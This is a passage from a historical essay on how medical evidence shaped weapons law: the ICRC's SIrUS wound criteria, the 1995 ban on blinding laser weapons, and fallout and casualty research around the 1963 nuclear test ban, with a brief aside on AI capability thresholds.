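The reply works for a standard rifle, but less well for one built for sniping. Its telescopic sight and precise barrel are part of the design, and they foreseeably cause more bullets to hit vital organs. The baseline is also a problem because its figures came from real wars, so they already reflected luck and how soldiers used the weapons, as well as design. To apply the 25% limit to design alone, a reviewer would need a death figure that did not depend on how soldiers aimed the rifle, and hospitals could not supply one.

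Anti-tank weapons caused a more basic problem. They have to destroy armour, and they often kill the crew inside. Coupland accepted that such a weapon seemed to exceed the mortality limit, but said that the criterion could not settle the matter "because of the military need to use such weapons". This is a sensible answer, but it brings back the weighing of harm against military need that the numbers were supposed to replace. If military need can excuse an anti-tank missile, a general could argue that it also excuses a sniper's rifle or any other weapon on the list.

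### The governments' objections

Military lawyers concentrated on this missing comparison. McClelland, who carried out weapons reviews for the British Army, writes in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003) that the omission caused the greatest unease among government experts. The criteria left out military necessity, McClelland writes, and so gave "only half the equation".

The ICRC had already tried to fill this gap in 1999, when it asked states to establish whether a weapon would by design have any of the effects the project had identified, weigh those effects against its military usefulness, and consider whether another lawful weapon could do the same job. This proposal was much better but also more modest, because a bad score would only open a debate about a weapon that Coupland had hoped the score would settle.

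Critics also attacked the medical data, including the wound classification. ICRC hospitals treated people from particular wars who had survived the journey, much as the surgeons at Chitral had seen only survivors. Coupland could answer that the military publications covered deaths in the field, and that death rates were fairly constant across the weapons he compared. That is a reasonable defence of the averages, but it doesn't help much with a new weapon, for which no hospital has records.

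The American objection was about who should judge weapons. Parks (2001), in *Annual Report on International Efforts to Prohibit Military Small Arms*, accused the ICRC of trying to "wrest responsibility" for this from governments. He argued that only governments could do it, because they negotiate the treaties and fight the wars. Coupland maintained that doctors would make neither a legal nor a moral judgement, and would only give states a clear distinction to which they could apply their own. That describes the 1999 proposal well, but is harder to reconcile with the original criteria, which he had put forward as the means of determining whether an injury was superfluous.

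Parks had an interest in the outcome, since he did these reviews for the US Army, and he told an arms-industry audience that a completed review was "money in the bank". But he also had a practical reason for distrusting outside tests. In 1998 the ICRC had challenged a Norwegian-designed heavy machine-gun round as an illegal exploding bullet. According to Parks, the governments of the four countries that made the round insisted on a new test, which refuted the claim, and the ICRC dropped its objection.

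At the time, Switzerland was promoting its own test, which would have judged a rifle bullet by how far it travels through soft tissue before turning sideways. Parks replied that the standard American rounds turn after 11 or 12 centimetres on average, but that 15% turn sooner and 15% later. He accused the Swiss of treating the early ones as typical, and suspected them of seeking work for an army firing range. Even a precise laboratory measurement left open whether the law should judge a bullet by its average behaviour or its worst. States never added a protocol on bullets to the CCW.

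### How the project ended

In January 2001 the ICRC brought experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to Jongny-sur-Vevey in Switzerland (Daoust 2001, *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project*). Participants' accounts of the meeting differ mainly in tone. Parks says that military, medical and legal experts "roundly condemned" the SIrUS Project there and at an earlier meeting in 1999, and that the ICRC then let it lapse. *New wars, new weapons* (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey 2002) says more gently that the specific proposals were "not broadly accepted", but that all the experts agreed that legal reviews were important and wanted particularly rigorous ones for weapons that injure in unfamiliar ways. McClelland also found the criteria flawed, but credits the project with reviving interest in reviews, which most states had neglected.

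The medical factors remained in later ICRC guidance, but without percentage limits. In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, which Coupland contributed to, Lawand (2006) tells reviewers to consider the size of the wound, the likely death rate and whether a field hospital could treat the injury, and to weigh these against the weapon's military purpose.

It's hard to say whether this has ever kept a weapon out of service. By 2006 only six states had shown the ICRC the rules for their reviews. France and the United Kingdom said they carried out reviews too, but did not release the instructions.

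The original criteria would have failed even with more data. The 22% field mortality in the baseline came from recent wars, and deadlier wars would have produced a higher figure. The 25% limit was a choice that Coupland called conservative, but someone else could have proposed 15% or 40%, and no one could have used hospital records to prove them wrong. Defending any such limit requires deciding how much death and injury a given military advantage can justify, and governments did not want to decide that for all weapons at once.

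Measurement alone can't set a capability threshold for AI either. A test can show how often a model breaks into a computer network, but someone still has to decide what rate is unacceptable and how much weight to give the model's benefits.

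## How were blinding lasers banned before they were widely used?

In October 1995, states agreed to Protocol IV to the CCW, which bans lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. They banned the weapon because of that injury. This was an anticipatory ban, meaning one adopted before a technology is in wide use. Doctors who studied blinding lasers had very few battlefield patients to examine, whereas the surgeons who studied landmines had hundreds, so the doctors had to predict what the weapon would do.

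### From science fiction to four expert meetings

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by an ICRC lawyer who took part in the negotiations, gives the fullest account of what followed. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to say that blinding soldiers with lasers might already be illegal under the rule against superfluous injury. A few states that were interested in the weapons objected. Most of the others had heard of plans for lasers in space but not of lasers for infantry, and thought the weapons were science fiction. The conference only asked states to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the United Nations in 1986 and 1987, without success.

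The ICRC then started looking through military journals, found several articles on lasers meant to blind people, and called in experts.

| Meeting | Who came | What the ICRC wanted to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1989 | Laser and military specialists, ophthalmologists, psychologists who worked on blindness, lawyers | Would anyone make these weapons in quantity? Would they usually blind? Was that already illegal, and would a new rule help? |
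| May–June 1990 | Specialists in lasers and their effects on the eye | What would a battlefield laser do to an eye, and could anything prevent or treat it? |
| November 1990 | Doctors, surgeons and psychiatrists with experience of war injuries | How does blindness compare with the other injuries soldiers suffer? |
| April 1991 | 37 officials from 22 countries, in a personal capacity, and some of the earlier scientists | Does existing law prohibit blinding by laser, and should states agree a treaty? |

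In April 1991 the officials could not agree on whether existing law prohibited the weapons, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule, preferably a new CCW protocol. The ICRC drafted a resolution for the next Red Cross conference, which was due at the end of that year but did not take place until December 1995.

### What a laser pulse does to an eye

A laser pulse too weak to harm skin can destroy a retina, because the eye concentrates light. The cornea and lens focus visible and near-infrared light, with wavelengths between about 400 and 1,400 nanometres, onto a tiny spot at the back of the eye. This makes the beam at least 100,000 times as intense, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The heat kills that part of the retina. A very short pulse also produces a shock wave that bursts blood vessels, and the bleeding can spread and block vision even when the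 burn is at the edge of the retina. Binoculars make the injury worse because they collect more light.

No treatment restores a destroyed central retina. The ICRC's *Blinding laser weapons*, a question-and-answer document for sceptics, says surgery can sometimes help with damage at the retina's edge. But an eye surgeon would have to operate in a sterile theatre within about 48 hours, and that is unlikely to be possible near a battlefield.

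Goggles don't solve the problem either. They can block a known wavelength, but a laser can fire at several wavelengths at once or switch between them, and goggles that blocked them all would leave the wearer unable to see. Blinking is far too slow to protect the eyes. Human Rights Watch quotes US Air Force advice from 1988 that included "Use your hands to shield your eyes" and "Close one eye".

Doctors knew from accidents what laser eye injuries looked like. One study found 180 accidental cases in the United States between 1964 and 1994. More than 90% involved some loss of function, and 77% of those losses were permanent. In Germany, a 19-year-old civilian was watching an American tank on manoeuvres from about 25 metres away when he saw a bright red flash and his sight deteriorated in both eyes. After reviewing his case and others, his doctors concluded that no medical therapy was effective.

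### "Isn't it better to blind than to kill?"

Governments that opposed a ban said that a blinded soldier was at least alive, and that soldiers already risked injuries just as bad. The ICRC called the November 1990 meeting largely because of this argument.

Most people hit by ordinary weapons survive. Rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996), a law review article by a consultant who attended the treaty talks for Human Rights Watch. The ICRC estimated that 60% of war casualties survive and fully recover. So for many soldiers, the alternative to being blinded was a wound that would heal. The psychiatrists and disability specialists also considered blindness much more disabling than most battlefield injuries. It affects work, reading and movement at once, often causes severe depression, and has no prosthesis comparable to an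 artificial leg.

The ICRC also expected soldiers to use lasers alongside guns. A soldier cannot tell from several hundred metres away whether a laser has blinded an enemy, so he would probably shoot as well, and a blinded enemy is an easy target. This is plausible, but it is a guess about tactics and is weaker evidence than the figures on recovery.

The US Army accepted most of the medical evidence but reached the opposite conclusion. In September 1988 its Judge Advocate General, the army's senior lawyer, signed *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), which the ICRC later reprinted. W. Hays Parks, who later criticised the SIrUS Project, prepared the memorandum. He described the same 100,000-fold concentration of light and the same irreversible damage, but argued that laser injury was "more humane" because shell fragments and mines had always blinded soldiers and often killed them as well.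 He also noted that US disability tables ranked blindness equal to other permanent disabilities.

Parks also thought a ban would be inconsistent. Under one, an army could lawfully blind soldiers riding on a tank if it aimed a laser at the tank to guide a missile, but could not aim the same laser at a soldier walking ten metres away. This distinction is less odd than he suggested because, as the ICRC observed, the law already prohibits attacks on civilians while accepting that some civilians will die in attacks on other targets.

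His main factual disagreement with the ICRC's experts was that he believed suitable protective equipment could minimise injuries. The rest of the dispute was about how to apply the law, so more data on retinas would not have settled it.

### How the indifference ended

The ICRC published the findings of all four meetings in a book in 1993 and sent it to every state. Most governments remained indifferent. Doswald-Beck recalls that officials readily accepted the need to protect civilians, but many found it hard to believe the law limited what they could do to soldiers in combat. The opportunity to negotiate came from the campaign against landmines. France had asked for a conference to review the CCW, other governments wanted it to deal with landmines, and Sweden had to press hard before they agreed to include anything else.

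In September 1994 the ICRC published a shorter document, an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* It explained the injury that lasers cause. The cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, linking an unfamiliar weapon to one that people already detested. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and veterans' groups joined the call for a ban. Twenty-five countries, including Sweden, supported a protocol by January 1995.

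This was not enough, because the CCW works by consensus and the United States opposed any protocol on blinding lasers. According to Arkin, the US delegate, Michael Matheson, said the problems a protocol would cause for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits". In February President Clinton told three members of Congress that the issue might divert attention from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing, since all three were prominent in the campaign against landmines.

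Doswald-Beck writes that two devices then ended the indifference of many ministries, which had assumed that blinding lasers were a long way off. In the spring of 1995 Norinco, a Chinese company, exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. The sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among the device's main applications, and the specifications gave a range of two to three kilometres for this. Meanwhile the US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted onto an M16 rifle. The army described it as a way to find and jam enemy optical equipment, but also stated that it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet.

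In a report that May, Human Rights Watch (1995) named ten American laser weapon programmes and described how they could blind people. The report, the press coverage and further contacts by the ICRC prompted a high-level Pentagon review. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in support of a ban.

The Pentagon acted inconsistently. On 31 August it awarded a contract for the first LCMS weapons. Human Rights Watch reports $16.8 million for 50 weapons and 25 training units, while Arkin reports $12 million for 20. The next day Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban them. On 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the text, the Pentagon ordered the army to cancel the LCMS.

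Perry had changed American policy, but his statement did not concede that Parks had been wrong about the law. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that "whether legal or not", blinding made many people uncomfortable and met "no ascertainable military requirements". On 1 November Parks argued in a new memorandum, described by Peters, that states had not agreed that blinding an individual enemy soldier was illegal, and had meant to prohibit only mass blinding. Perry rejected this in May 1996 and confirmed that the protocol prohibited using a weapon designed to blind, even against one soldier.

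### What the protocol prohibits

The ICRC had wanted to ban blinding with any weapon, and its proposal began with the words "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Several governments would only accept a ban that named a type of weapon, and the protocol that states adopted on 13 October 1995 is narrower.

Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The phrase "specifically designed" came from Perry's announcement, and delegations disagreed about its meaning. France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. At the ICRC's urging, the delegates specified that the ban applies even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions". States that join also promise not to transfer such weapons to anyone, but they may still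 make them. Ten states wanted to prohibit production, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

Article 2 deals with other military lasers. An early draft prohibited using any laser to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could face war crimes charges. Germany replied that delegates should worry about the people who might be blinded. The final text instead requires states to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid causing permanent blindness, including training their forces.

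Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. This let armies keep the lasers they depended on, such as rangefinders, which measure the distance to a target, and designators, which guide weapons to it. Human Rights Watch did not want to ban these lasers either, because they can make attacks more accurate.

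The words about optical equipment left a gap. A laser aimed at a pair of binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is deliberate and therefore cannot be incidental. That reading is sensible, but a government could cite the text to dispute it. The gap may already have mattered, though the following claims come from one side in a war. In October 2018 a Ukrainian border guard watching Russian-backed forces through binoculars saw a yellow flash and lost 80% of the function of his right eye, according to *Blinding weapons*, a page on a laser safety website. Ukraine's border service called it the seventh case in which Russian-led forces had used blinding lasers since 2014.

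The dividing line in Article 1 depends on a device's purpose, which an inspector could not learn by measuring its laser beam. Many rangefinders work at 1,064 nanometres, well inside the dangerous band, and Human Rights Watch conceded that no technical test could separate them from laser weapons. The X-ray test in the CCW's first protocol therefore has no equivalent here.

Medical experts also advised delegates on how to define blindness, and the delegates took only part of their advice. Professor Marshall, a specialist in laser eye injuries, explained in Vienna that the standard measure, visual acuity, shows how blurred a person's sight is. That suits cataracts, but a laser destroys part of the retina, so he recommended describing the disability in words. The delegates did so in Article 4, but some insisted on a number as well so that violations could be established, and one delegation said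 its weapons designers needed the figure. The delegates chose acuity below 20/200, which means being unable to see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 200.

### Why did states agree?

The medical evidence came years before the ban, but Perry did not cite it in his announcement, where he said more in defence of useful lasers than against harmful ones. The evidence probably did more to persuade other governments. In 1986 hardly any state took the issue seriously. By January 1995, before Norinco had exhibited its device, a sizeable group wanted a ban. The main developments between those dates were the expert meetings and the lobbying that drew on them.

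Low military value is a better explanation for the American reversal. By 1995 the United States had spent more than $400 million on these weapons without fully fielding any of them. A laser gunner needs a clear line of sight, and cannot easily tell whether he has hit the target or by how much he has missed. Perry found that few senior officers considered blinding useful or appropriate. The military did give something up, since the army had planned to buy about 2,500 LCMS units for $275 million. But the Pentagon is unlikely to have given up rangefinders on the same medical evidence, and it made sure the ban did not cover them.

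Powerful armies also had their own reasons to want a ban. The ICRC's experts expected the weapons to be light, cheap and easy to copy. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, they thought developed countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most, after which those countries' own soldiers would be targets.

The narrow wording explains why the United States, Britain and France could accept a ban. It does not explain why anyone wanted one.

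Earlier attempts to restrict weapons in advance suggest that moral expectations mattered more than detailed knowledge of the weapons' effects. States gave up explosive bullets in 1868, before armies had used them widely. In 1899 they agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, although nobody knew how aerial bombing would develop. In both cases they had little battlefield evidence and relied on existing ideas about what soldiers may do to each other. The campaigners of the 1990s also drew on existing ideas when they compared lasers to gas. Peters thinks that the case against blinding lasers may rest largely on policy and the belief that they are horrific. But officials who said "better blinded than killed" did not find the weapon horrific enough, so campaigners also needed the doctors' evidence.

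Moral expectations were also not enough to keep the ban on bombing. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewing the ban. Britain, which had refused to join in 1899, now favoured renewal because it feared that air power would threaten its navy. By the end of the First World War all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. The ban on blinding lasers might also have failed if the lasers had helped to win battles. It came into force on 30 July 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). The mass blinding that the experts feared has not happened, perhaps because the ban worked or perhaps because the weapon was never very useful.

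### A forecast with a known mechanism

Doswald-Beck probably overstates the protocol's novelty by describing it as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used on the battlefield. US military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, and in 1997 the CIA put the number of documented Iranian casualties at over 4,000. That figure came too late to influence the negotiators, who knew of no army that had blinding lasers in general service.

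The experts therefore had to forecast how many armies would buy the weapons and how they would use them. In 1990 medical specialists estimated that 25% to 50% of soldiers without eye protection would suffer some loss of vision in battles where lasers were used. Nobody could check this estimate, so a sceptic could reasonably have called it a guess.

Predicting the injury required much less guesswork. Specialists understood how the eye focuses a beam and what the heat and shock wave do to the retina, and eye doctors had seen the results in accident victims. Parks accepted this evidence but rejected the conclusion. Opponents could still dispute the law or say that the weapons would never reach the battlefield, but the second argument became much harder to make after Norinco printed a sales leaflet for such a weapon.

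## What did medical evidence change about nuclear weapons?

Doctors and scientists had two kinds of evidence against nuclear weapons. They measured fallout, the radioactive debris from test explosions, in milk, bones and children's teeth. They also estimated, from models alone, how many people would die in a nuclear war. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The casualty estimates described a far greater harm, but their effect on the number of weapons is much harder to find.

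### How strontium-90 gets into a tooth

A large nuclear explosion throws radioactive material into the stratosphere, and rain and snow gradually bring it down. One of the most hazardous components is strontium-90, which takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity. Because it resembles calcium chemically, plants absorb it from the soil, and it passes into the milk of cows that eat them. About half the strontium-90 in people's diet came from milk, according to the Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for the public.

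Bones absorb strontium-90 too, but they exchange minerals throughout life, and researchers could usually get samples only from the dead. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was responsible for American tests, was studying bones from autopsies without asking the families. The crown of a baby tooth forms before birth and in infancy, and then keeps its strontium. A tooth that falls out at seven therefore reflects how much strontium-90 the child and its mother consumed about seven years earlier.

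The biochemist Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, worked out how much of the strontium in milk ends up in a tooth. About 32% of the calcium in the crown of a front tooth arrives before birth and 68% afterwards. A pregnant woman's body filters out most of the strontium, so the fetus has only 18% as much per gram of calcium as her diet, which in turn has about 1.6 times as much as milk. Rosenthal assumed that a bottle-fed baby retains 80% of the milk's concentration. This gives:

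0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 0.8 ≈ 0.64

The teeth he measured had 0.63 times the concentration in milk. He had chosen the 80% as a reasonable middle value, which makes the match less impressive, but the straight-line relationship held as fallout rose and fell.

### The Baby Tooth Survey

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed collecting baby teeth around the world to measure children's exposure to fallout. That year the US Public Health Service reported strontium-90 levels in milk from five American cities, and St. Louis had the highest. Scientists and citizens there had just founded the Committee for Nuclear Information, which began the Baby Tooth Survey in December under the physician Louise Reiss.

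The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* describes how the survey worked. The committee wanted 50,000 teeth a year, so it distributed forms through schools, libraries and dentists. Children who sent in a tooth received a button with the words "I gave my tooth to science". Volunteers telephoned parents for missing details, and dentists examined each tooth. The committee then pooled teeth from the same birth year to get enough material to test. A commercial laboratory in New Jersey made the first measurements. By 1970 the committee had collected more than 300,000 teeth.

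Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, as *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*. She reported on 20,439 teeth that the survey had collected in 1959 and 1960. Teeth and bones that developed in the same conditions had taken up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio, so researchers could measure teeth instead of bones. Children born in 1954 had far more strontium-90 in their front teeth than those born in 1951. Whether a baby had drunk breast milk or cow's milk made no appreciable difference.

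The survey measured exposure but did not show that anyone had become ill. Mangano notes that the researchers never used the teeth to assess health risks, and about a decade after Reiss's paper, Rosenthal still called the biological effects of such levels unknown. The Public Health Service's milk measurements had already shown that children were consuming strontium-90. The survey added proof that the strontium-90 stayed in their bodies, and it involved thousands of families in the research.

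### Did the survey persuade Kennedy?

According to The Appendix, the survey "ultimately persuaded" President Kennedy to sign the test ban. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* project, which is now studying the donors' health, also says he cited the findings. Accounts of the survey often report that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 as those born in 1950.

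Nobody could have measured that rise in baby teeth before the treaty. The table gives Rosenthal's averages for front teeth in St. Louis, in picocuries (a very small unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium. The last column is based on the assumption that children lose these teeth at age six or seven.

| Year of birth | Strontium-90 | When the teeth fell out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1952–54 | about 0.45 | 1958–61 |
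| 1956 | 2.19 | 1962–63 |
| 1957 | 2.79 | 1963–64 |
| 1958 | 3.46 | 1964–65 |
| Late 1963 to early 1964 | 10.6 | 1969–71 |

Rytomaa's *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963* notes that the St. Louis analyses published in 1961 and 1963 covered children born between 1949 and 1957. The Missouri Encyclopedia reports that, shortly before the treaty, the survey announced a thirtyfold increase in strontium-90 since 1951. For the teeth of children born in 1957 to show this increase, the 1951 level would have to be below 0.1, so the thirtyfold figure may have relied partly on milk or on the bones of stillborn babies, which the researchers had also tested.

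The Missouri Encyclopedia also suggests that the survey contributed to President Eisenhower's earlier pause in testing. But he publicly offered to stop in August 1958, four months before the survey began.

The most vivid evidence for the popular story is a phone call from Kennedy to the Reiss home, which Louise Reiss's son remembers answering. The Week's *Louise Reiss, 1920–2011* dates the call to 1961, and the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* dates it to spring 1962. Kennedy may well have called, but the United States resumed atmospheric tests on 25 April 1962. He had supported a test ban since 1956, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, so he did not need the survey to convince him.

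In his televised *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (July 1963), Kennedy listed fallout second among four reasons for the treaty, after reducing tension with the Soviet Union and before preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and limiting the arms race. He didn't mention the baby teeth survey, but he spoke of children and grandchildren "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood", the diseases people feared from strontium-90. According to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, the survey's results went to his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The research may therefore have influenced how Kennedy argued for the treaty.

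### Eric Reiss's testimony

Mangano writes that Louise Reiss's husband Eric, a professor of medicine, presented the survey's tooth results to the Senate in support of the treaty. But the statement that he and seven colleagues prepared for a congressional subcommittee on 21 August 1963 was about a different hazard near the Nevada Test Site, iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland (Blumenthal, Commoner and colleagues, 1963). The committee had testified before on worldwide fallout, so Eric Reiss may have discussed the teeth on another occasion.

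The AEC had judged safety near the site mainly by how much radiation reached people from outside their bodies. The St. Louis group calculated that if a cow grazed where radiation was just within the AEC's limit, a child who drank its milk could receive 175 to 1,200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) to the thyroid. The group used a British risk estimate to conclude that about one in 290 children exposed to 100 rads might develop thyroid cancer. The AEC could have responded to this evidence without a test ban by warning families to drink powdered milk or milk from elsewhere until the iodine, which has a half-life of only eight days, decayed.

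The three governments had signed the treaty on 5 August, so this testimony could influence only the Senate's decision to approve it. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) make this more modest claim about the tooth survey, saying it played an important role in ratification. In September the Senate voted 80 to 19 in favour, 14 votes more than the treaty needed.

### How an uncertain risk became unacceptable

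The wider evidence on fallout had more influence than the evidence from teeth alone. In *Political Fallout*, the historian Higuchi argues that fallout became unacceptable through a "politics of risk", in which governments, scientists and citizens fought over how uncertain the harm was and who had the right to impose it.

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with almost twice the expected force and contaminated the crew of a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Japanese officials tried to reassure consumers by testing tuna against very strict standards, but they found more contaminated fish, which caused a national panic.

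In June 1956, official scientific committees in the United States and Britain published reassuring assessments of genetic damage, but they disagreed sharply about the cancer risk from strontium-90. Supporters of a test ban could argue that governments should suspend tests while experts disagreed, without having to show which committee was right. Others objected that testing harmed people who had never agreed to the risk. From 1958 to 1960, community surveys in America and Britain found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit that their assurances of safety had a weak scientific basis.

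Medical evidence did not produce overwhelming public opposition to nuclear testing. In a July 1961 Gallup poll, Americans approved of tests by two to one, according to the JFK Library. The Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing that September, the United States followed in April 1962, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Higuchi acknowledges that this looks like indifference to fallout, but argues that some leaders and advisers still found fallout morally objectionable.

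### Why the treaty came in 1963

Disagreement over verification had held up a complete test ban for years. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the dispute through declassified American documents. In 1958 experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But inspectors might have to visit the site to tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Americans first wanted 20 inspections a year, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow two or three at most, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered his country's weakness.

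The obvious compromise was to ban all tests except those underground, which neither side could reliably monitor from outside the other's territory. The United States had suggested this in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until late spring 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war, and both leaders wanted to reduce tension. In June Kennedy called for better relations with Moscow in a speech that Khrushchev praised. Negotiators finished the treaty in ten days in July.

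Kennedy also wanted to stop more countries, especially China, from getting nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union worried about West Germany getting them. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that an atmospheric ban would help much, because a new nuclear power could develop its weapons underground. The treaty was a good way to reduce fallout, but it would have been a poor choice if Kennedy had only wanted to prevent the spread of weapons.

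The evidence on fallout therefore probably contributed to the ban. It came before the ban, Kennedy cited it, and it helped make testing an international issue. But it cannot explain why Khrushchev accepted in 1963 what he had previously refused. And because he refused inspectors, an atmospheric ban would have been the easiest to agree on even if underground tests had released just as much fallout.

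### What the test ban left legal

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions as long as they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Kennedy told Americans that the treaty would not reduce nuclear stockpiles, stop the production of nuclear weapons or restrict their use in war.

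The treaty worked well against fallout. Rosenthal found that strontium-90 in St. Louis milk fell from an average of 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in early 1964 to about 9 from 1967 on. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years, but they eventually stopped too. Higuchi observes that no country that has since declared itself a nuclear power has tested in the atmosphere.

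The Limited Test Ban Treaty did much less to restrain the arms race. Burr and Montford argue that it even helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. Underground tests also leaked radiation. In August 1963, Blumenthal and colleagues warned that at least seven had already released radioactive clouds, and the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes later American and Soviet leaks that crossed borders. Washington and Moscow had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticise each other publicly over possible breaches.

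Governments adopted a treaty against all nuclear explosions in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he wanted to resume nuclear testing, which the Arms Control Association (2025) called a very serious threat to the norm against testing. The United States last carried out an explosive test in 1992, and only North Korea has carried one out since 1998, according to AFSA's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*. After Trump's announcement, the National Security Journal found that no nuclear-armed country had indicated it would break the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests.

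### Two bombs on Boston

The second kind of evidence began with a group of doctors who met in the early 1960s at the cardiologist Bernard Lown's home in the Boston suburbs to study what a nuclear war would do to their patients. They founded Physicians for Social Responsibility, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published their papers on 31 May 1962. *Chain Reactions* (Miller, 2018) describes the model.

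The doctors assumed that the Soviet Union would explode a 20-megaton bomb at ground level in Boston and an 8-megaton bomb at Hanscom Air Force Base to the northwest. They based this on a congressional subcommittee's scenario, so critics could not easily accuse them of inventing an extreme attack. Their injury data came from Hiroshima, Nagasaki, and the firestorm that conventional bombs caused in Hamburg.

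On these assumptions, the Boston bomb would destroy everything within four miles, including reinforced concrete buildings and deep blast shelters. Of the 3.3 to 3.7 million people in the metropolitan area, about two million would die immediately from blast and heat. Another million would need medical care. People in shelters up to 15 miles away would probably die too, because buildings collapsed on them or fires used up the oxygen.

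These estimates required a huge extrapolation. A 20-megaton bomb is more than a thousand times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and nobody had seen such a weapon explode over a city. The number of deaths would also depend on the weather, the warning people had and where the bomb fell. But the doctors' main argument did not depend on a precise number, because a small fraction of a million casualties would have overwhelmed Boston's hospitals.

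### Why medicine could offer no useful response

Most of Boston's hospitals and medical staff were inside the zone of total destruction. The attack would therefore create a million patients and remove most of the people and equipment that could treat them. Lown and two colleagues, Victor Sidel and Jack Geiger, expected the surviving doctors to face constant requests for euthanasia, and thought existing medical ethics offered no easy answer. They wrote that since doctors could not treat the consequences, doctors must explore a new form of preventive medicine, "the prevention of thermonuclear war".

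Medical evidence gave physicians a professional reason to speak about war. They knew how many burn patients a hospital could treat, and generals had no greater authority on that question. The evidence also undermined the idea that shelters and emergency planning could make a nuclear war tolerable. But it didn't show how to prevent one. A doctor might conclude that governments should disarm, while a general who accepted the same figures could conclude that they needed enough weapons to deter an attack.

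In 1980 Lown and other American doctors joined Soviet colleagues to found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). By 1985 its affiliates had 145,000 members in forty countries, and that year it won the Nobel Peace Prize. The World Health Organization (WHO) gave the subject official standing by convening an international committee of scientists and health experts, which reported on the health effects of nuclear war in 1983 and 1987. A shorter WHO report in 1993 also covered the production and testing of the weapons.

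### What did leaders learn from the casualty models?

Leaders already knew a nuclear war would be catastrophic. In the same 1963 address, Kennedy said an exchange lasting less than an hour could kill more than 300 million Americans, Europeans and Russians, and he quoted Khrushchev's warning that the survivors would "envy the dead". He then assured viewers that the United States would keep the nuclear strength it needed.

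IPPNW reached the public. In June 1982 Soviet television broadcast a discussion between IPPNW doctors in full, and millions of people watched it, according to the group's *Studies, reports, other print resources*. American networks refused to show it. The Soviet government controlled television, so it must have been willing for its citizens to hear the message, but that doesn't show that it changed its military plans.

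In the joint editorial *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), doctors and journal editors make the stronger claim that evidence about the consequences of nuclear war "contributed significantly" to ending the Cold War arms race. They cite two articles. One is about nuclear winter, the prediction by physicists and climate scientists that smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the Earth. Three of the people who wrote the editorial also co-wrote the other article.

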